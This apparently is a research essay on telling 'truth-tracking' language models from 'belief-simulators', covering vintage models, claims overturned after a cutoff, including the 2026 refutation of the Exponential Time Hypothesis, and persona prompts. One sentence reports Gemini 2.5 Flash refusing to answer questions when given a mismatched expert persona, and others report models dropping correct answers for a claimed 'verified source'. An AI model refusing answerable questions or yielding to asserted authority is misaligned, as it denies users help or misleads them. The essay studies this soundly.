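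The rest of the answer might help a little. Gordon was right about contagion but recommended heavy bleeding, so a model that gave both opinions would probably be repeating his treatise. A model that accepted contagion and rejected the bleeding would at least have separated his good idea from his bad one. But the rival camp had already argued that bleeding weakened the patients, so the model could have taken one opinion from each side without weighing the evidence for either.

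The tester would also still choose the question knowing that this minority turned out to be right. A model that simply favored dissenting views would score well on a list of vindicated dissenters, and its score would be just as high if it also endorsed every crank theory of the period.

A wrong answer would also be hard to interpret. If the clean model gave inflammation as the cause, it might be simulating the majority, or it might be too weak to work out what Gordon's table implies. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6% on the harder of two sets of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, scored 51.6%. Unfamiliar wording may explain some of the gap. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of common-sense questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen's fell from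 66% to 54%.

Some early evidence suggests that vintage models can go beyond what their texts contain. Levine and colleagues showed them a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. One model received a function that shifts every letter five places forward and wrote the function that undoes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. So far, though, every success has been a one-line program or a small change to an example. Underwood and colleagues also measured low scores for Talkie's free writing, which suggests that it would struggle to set out a long argument.

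A model trained only on text up to 1840 would probably be even weaker, because it would have much less to learn from. If a truth-tracker that weak gave the right answer only 10% of the time, and a simulator gave it 5% of the time, a wrong answer would lower the probability that the model is a truth-tracker from 0.50 to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 0.49.

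## Which tests could tell a truth-tracker from a belief-simulator?

Vintage models are still so weak that we can learn little from their mistakes, so a tester may do better with a modern model. The tester then needs a question that a truth-tracker and a belief-simulator would probably answer differently. Researchers have run parts of several such tests, but apparently none in full.

### Claims that fell after a model's cutoff

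Suppose a model's training texts stop in 2025, and in 2026 experts give up a claim that nearly all of them had accepted. The training texts can't include the reversal. If the model's answers already expressed more doubt about the claim than the experts had, that is some evidence that the answers depended on something other than expert opinion.

One doubtful answer could be luck, so a proper test needs many claims:

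1. The tester lists claims that future proofs or experiments are likely to settle, without knowing which way.
2. For each claim, the tester asks specialists for the probability that it is true, e, and asks the model for its own probability, m.
3. A few years later, the tester sees which claims have survived and fits the equation

L(claim survives) = a + b × L(e) + c × L(m)

Here L(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. b measures how well the experts' confidence predicts survival, and c measures how much the model's confidence adds to that prediction. c should be about 0 for a belief-simulator and positive for a truth-tracker.

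Measuring e is the hard part. If the tester polls only a few professors and the model has absorbed the views of thousands, a pure simulator may estimate expert opinion better than the poll does, which would make c positive even though the model isn't tracking truth. The same could happen if specialists already doubt a claim that the polled experts still accept.

Getting m is easier, because a model's weights stay fixed. A tester can question an open model from 2025 today, as long as it can't search the web. Experts, however, would probably remember having been more doubtful than they were, as Fischhoff's students did, so the test needs expert opinions recorded beforehand.

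Theoretical computer science has just supplied some. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, contains a document that Gasarch wrote about two years earlier and never published. It describes three conjectures as widely believed:

- **3SUM:** Given n whole numbers, do any three of them add up to zero? A clever method takes about n² steps, and experts thought that no method could do substantially better.
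- **All-pairs shortest paths:** Finding the cheapest route between every two points of a network with n points takes about n³ steps. Experts expected no substantial improvement here either.
- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis:** The time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

All three conjectures were refuted in October 2026. Anthropic obtained a method for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps and one for shortest paths that takes about n^2.9995, and OpenAI refuted the third. Gasarch had also believed a fourth conjecture, about unique games, which OpenAI's AI proved, so he counts himself right on one out of four. OpenAI had already disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, recalls suggesting at the time that such results might stay rare, a forecast that held for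 about three months.

These four conjectures would make a poor test by themselves. Suppose that experts gave each a probability of 0.9. A simulator that did the same would have an average Brier score of 0.61, where lower is better. A model that gave every conjecture 0.6 would score 0.31, without distinguishing the true ones from the false. If such cases were part of a list of 100 claims, of which 90 held up, the simulator would score 0.09 and the model that always gave 0.6 would score 0.18. A model that gave 0.9 to the claims that held up and 0.6 to those that failed would score 0.045. The tester therefore has to include enough claims that held up to reward a model for giving lower probabilities to the right claims, rather than to all of them.

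Medicine offers more cases, but fewer of them clearly distinguish a truth-tracker from a belief-simulator. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which the verdict of a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of the evidence, had changed. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer. In those cases, a model that was confident before the reviewers were may have been right early, but it wouldn't have contradicted anyone.

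*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open models on many claims, including 395 real reversals, medical practices that had been standard until a randomized trial overturned them. The study also trained probes on the models' internal activity. Among claims with strong evidence, the probes separated the true ones from the overturned ones almost perfectly. But the true claims in that group all came from a public-health task force's findings and the false ones all came from the list of reversals, so a probe could separate them by source alone. The paper reports this result as an artifact and draws no conclusion from it.

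When the same models graded the evidence behind each claim on a four-point scale, the typical model chose the right grade 22% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. A tester who asked models like these for m might get little more than noise.

No published study seems to have recorded a model's confidence in a set of claims before some were overturned and compared it with expert opinion from the same date. Two come close. One, *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), asked models whether claims from materials science papers were feasible. They did about as well on papers from after their training cutoffs as on older ones, so memorised results are unlikely to explain their performance. But a well-read materials scientist could probably have judged many of the claims correctly too, and the paper notes that the most important results often run counter to expectations.

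*SciPredict* (2026) had models predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The experts had a good sense of which outcomes they could predict, as their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models lacked this sense of what they could predict, which matters for any test that relies on a model's confidence.

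### Evidence against authority

Waiting for experts to change their minds is slow. A tester can instead put evidence in the prompt alongside expert opinion that contradicts it, and see which one changes the model's answer.

Roberton's letter about the Manchester midwife would work well. Sixteen of about 410 women died, and all sixteen were among her thirty patients. If it made no difference who attended a birth, the chance of this would be less than one in 10^20. For the other version of the data, the tester can spread the sixteen deaths evenly over all 410 women, so that only one of her patients dies. The tester then adds a sentence saying that leading physicians either accept or deny that attendants carry the fever. This gives four prompts, each asking whether attendants carry the fever, and the table shows invented but plausible answers.

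| Deaths | Stated expert opinion | Truth-tracker's probability | Belief-simulator's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one midwife | Accepts | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Follow one midwife | Denies | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Evenly spread | Accepts | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Evenly spread | Denies | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two kinds of model differ most where the data and the experts conflict. For a truth-tracker, expert opinion is evidence too, but strong data should outweigh it.

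To compare the two influences, a tester needs to measure them in the same unit. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. When the experts deny contagion, changing the data raises the truth-tracker's probability in the table from 0.10 to 0.85, or 17 decibans. When the deaths follow one midwife, changing the experts' opinion raises it from 0.85 to 0.95, or 5 decibans. The same two changes move the simulator by about 4 and 16 decibans, respectively.

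Modern models have probably learned about Roberton's letter through Holmes, so a real test should use an invented disease or less familiar figures. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay (2018)* describes a suitable example. Around 1870 Simpson compared deaths after amputations in many hospitals and found that they rose with the number of beds. Simpson blamed poor ventilation and too little air for each patient, whereas doctors today would look first at infection. A tester could give a model the figures, which were informative, with or without Simpson's explanation, which was at best incomplete.

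Even with unfamiliar data, a model could pass the test by simulating good statisticians, since any good statistician would see that the deaths follow one midwife. If that simulation led it to correct conclusions that the relevant experts reject, its answers would follow the truth and it would count as a truth-tracker on that subject. But the result would cover only evidence that fits in a prompt. It wouldn't show whether the model had weighed the evidence in its training texts in the same way.

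### Studies that varied one side

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, varied how authoritative a claim sounded and supplied no data to support it. They asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct. In the open models, hedged suggestions had the least effect and verified sources the most, so these models were responding to how authoritative the note sounded.

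This looks like the behaviour of a belief-simulator, but a truth-tracker might do the same. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, gives the remaining 10% to the alternative, and expects verified sources to be right 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, once such a source supports the alternative, its probability rises to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68

and the model should switch. Deferring to a source is only clearly a mistake if the model also has good evidence that the source is wrong.

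Igoe and colleagues instead gave models data and no opinions. They built 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. They showed models up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time, and asked after each how likely the hypothesis was. The right answer came from an experiment the models hadn't seen, so no expert's opinion about the hypothesis affected the scoring.

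On average, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction, rising after supporting results and falling after contrary ones. Claude Opus 5 rated a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about 75% of the time, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that its Brier score was no better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. The models also reacted too strongly to single results and gave different answers when the results came in a different order. Training a fairly small open model on measured outcomes improved its score to 0.177 in the best version. Evidence can evidently change models' answers, but this experiment didn't include anyone contradicting the evidence.

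### Testimony about fevers and spirits

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) comes closer to varying both sides. One of its experiments gave six models a description of two men in an invented village who had each forecast the river's level for twenty weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated explanations of local events, each endorsed by one of the men. For example, one explanation attributed a summer fever to the goat pens on the east bank, and another attributed it to the spirits of the burial ground.

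In five of the models, an endorsement from the better forecaster raised belief in natural explanations by 18 to 30 points more, on a 100-point scale, than one from the worse forecaster. For explanations involving spirits, the difference was at most 6 points. The models' answers therefore depended on both the source's record and the kind of claim. But the models had no evidence about the fever itself, and the story never states its cause. Adding a table of which households kept goats and which fell ill would test whether the models rely on evidence or authority.

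Another of Guan's experiments shows why the tester should ask for the model's own view and not a persona's. The models played real survey participants, each with a description of that person's background and attitudes. Their starting confidence in religious beliefs averaged between 5.1 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, close to the real participants' 5.4. After a trusted expert who shared the belief said that how it worked was "a mystery", the real participants lowered their confidence by 0.61 points, while the simulated participants' confidence hardly changed, with shifts between −0.25 and +0.09.

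A simulated physician might likewise start with the beliefs of a physician in 1840 but then react to Roberton's letter in a way that no physician of the time would have. If the simulated physician changed its mind, we couldn't tell whether a real one would have done the same, or whether the model was reasoning from the evidence.

### Ten fringe papers

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot sources that contradict mainstream physics. They uploaded ten gravitational-wave papers from viXra, a repository for alternative views, to a custom version of GPT-5.1. They made a second version with ten papers about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces and that no accepted theory can derive.

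Two physicists scored the ordinary chatbot's answers between 6 and 10 out of ten, and the altered chatbots' answers mostly between 0 and 2. When asked whether the fine-structure constant follows from a deeper law, one of the altered chatbots answered yes and described ten derivations, based on things such as knots, packed spheres and the golden ratio.

Collins and colleagues gave the model ten papers, but also instructed it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. That makes the setup close to a persona prompt. A truth-tracker that follows instructions would have given the same answers, so the result doesn't show that the papers alone changed what the model treats as true. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run the model with the papers but without the instruction. They could also add measurements that contradict the papers and check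 whether the model's answers reflect the conflict.

### When a computer can check the answer

In some fields, a tester can find out what is true without relying on expert opinion. In mathematics, for example, a program can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. If a model proves something that nearly all experts had thought false, it cannot have copied the answer from the consensus.

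This happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The 3-SAT problem is to find out whether a set of yes-or-no variables can meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed that there is some number c above 0 for which every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. Better methods could lower the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to n.

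Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's method has an exponent of roughly n log log n / √(log n). This grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis and a stronger version of it are both false.

Researchers had used the two to show that many other problems are hard, including finding a large group of people in a network who all know one another. Those results lose their support, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true. A careful model should therefore give up the hypothesis without concluding that all of these problems are easy.

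Anthropic independently reached a similar result. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a formal proof in Lean.

The experts had not been careless. Gasarch's main reason for believing the hypothesis, apart from personal opinion, was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method. Only a proof could show that the consensus was wrong, because practical experience could never have done so. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm just tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

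Szeider also confirmed that the statement checked in Lean expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound. A computer can check the steps of a proof, but a person still has to check that the statement it proves is the intended one.

### Finding a proof and giving an opinion

The refutation is good evidence that an AI system can discover truths that experts don't believe. It is weaker evidence about how a model will answer a question put to it directly, because a search system can make many attempts and keep only those that pass the check. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one valid proof more than 99% of the time, even though nearly every answer is wrong.

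The failures are easy to overlook. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, but *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. A mathematician who got an unchecked answer to every problem would have had to work out which answers to believe.

Checking alone can't explain how a model produces a long valid proof, because a program that typed at random would never produce one, however many attempts it made. Something in the model must have guided it towards valid steps, including steps that no expert had written down in that order. Developers can also use the same kind of check in training, which is a reason to expect a modern model to follow the truth in mathematics, and the proof is some direct evidence that one does. Neither the reason nor the evidence carries over easily to medicine,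 where no program can check an answer about the cause of a disease.

A tester could measure the gap between finding and asserting by giving the same model, with a cutoff before October 2026, three tasks:

1. Give the probability that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, without working through it.
2. Think about the question at length, then give the probability again.
3. Search for a proof or a refutation, with Lean to check each attempt.

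A belief-simulator should repeat the experts' confidence in the first task and probably in the second. A truth-tracker might too in the first task, because the right answer took a lot of work to find, but in the second its confidence should fall as its reasoning uncovers the new method. Anthropic's statement on how Claude found the algorithm doesn't include what the model would have answered if someone had just asked it.

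Such a test could use two new conjectures from the November post. Gasarch suggests replacing the old belief about 3SUM with the conjecture that no method takes substantially fewer than n^1.5 steps, and proposes n^2.5 for shortest paths. Testers could record specialists' opinions and models' answers now, before anyone proves or refutes either conjecture.

### Better experts and future experts

If a model answering as a physician from 1840 gives outdated answers, a user might hope to get better ones by asking for a better expert. In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this on six models from OpenAI and Google. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Before each question, they told the model that it was, for example, a world-class expert in physics, and they ran each question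 25 times.

On the first set of questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when its field matched the question. On a second set of 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, expert personas helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, by up to about 9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer when it was assigned an expert persona from the wrong field. Personas with little knowledge did more harm. All three, a layperson, a young child and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

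This result does count against one kind of belief-simulator. If a model's ordinary answers followed what the average person believes, telling it to answer as a physicist should have helped a lot. But neither a truth-tracker nor a model that already simulates present-day experts would gain anything from the instruction. Even a large improvement wouldn't have separated those two, because experts wrote the answer key.

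Asking the model to answer as an "expert in 2150" does not get around the problem, even though a real expert from that year would know which of today's beliefs are wrong. The prompt for 1840 works because physicians of that time left books and later historians described them. For 2150, the model can draw only on forecasts, science fiction and present-day research, so it will produce what people now imagine future experts will think. For example, Charles Meigs, who admired Gordon for bleeding his patients, might well have predicted in 1842 that future physicians would bleed patients even earlier.

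A truth-tracker could do a little better if it had detected weaknesses in the present consensus and the future role made it more likely to mention them. Nobody can mark its answers about 2150 yet, but a tester could use a nearer date, asking a model whose training stopped in 2024 to answer as an expert at the end of 2026. A tester can now mark some of those answers, and if they are more accurate than both the model's ordinary answers and the expert opinion of 2024, that would be evidence of insight. This is the test of reversed claims with a different prompt, and it needs the same long list that includes claims that survived.

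### What the past-expert prompt is good for

The past-expert prompt can still show that a model keeps a simulated belief separate from its default answer. Guan's models rated religious beliefs above 5 out of 7 when playing survey participants, including religious ones, but between 2.1 and 3.4 when answering as themselves. A model that couldn't separate the two would be a poor tool for historians, and testers would have trouble interpreting its answers in a role.

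The prompt can also expose obvious leakage. If the model mentions streptococci, for example, later knowledge may also be affecting its reading of Roberton's letter. The prompt will miss subtler leaks, but it takes little effort to run, so it is a sensible first check before a more demanding test.

| Test | Truth-tracker | Belief-simulator | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-expert prompt | Period belief in the role, modern view outside it | The same | Both kinds of model pass |
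| Claims reversed after the cutoff | Its confidence helps predict which claims fall | Its confidence adds nothing to the experts' | General scepticism, or a poor measure of expert opinion |
| Evidence against authority | Strong data move the answer most | Stated opinion moves it most | The model recognises the case |
| Checkable claim, model only asked | Sometimes right where experts are wrong | Repeats the experts | The answer may be too hard to find without a search |
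| Search with a proof checker | Finds valid proofs | May find some too | The checker removes the errors |
| Present-day expert persona | Little change | Little change if it already simulates experts | Experts wrote the answer key |
| Expert in 2150 | Its best guess | What people imagine about the future | No texts from 2150, and no way to mark the answer |
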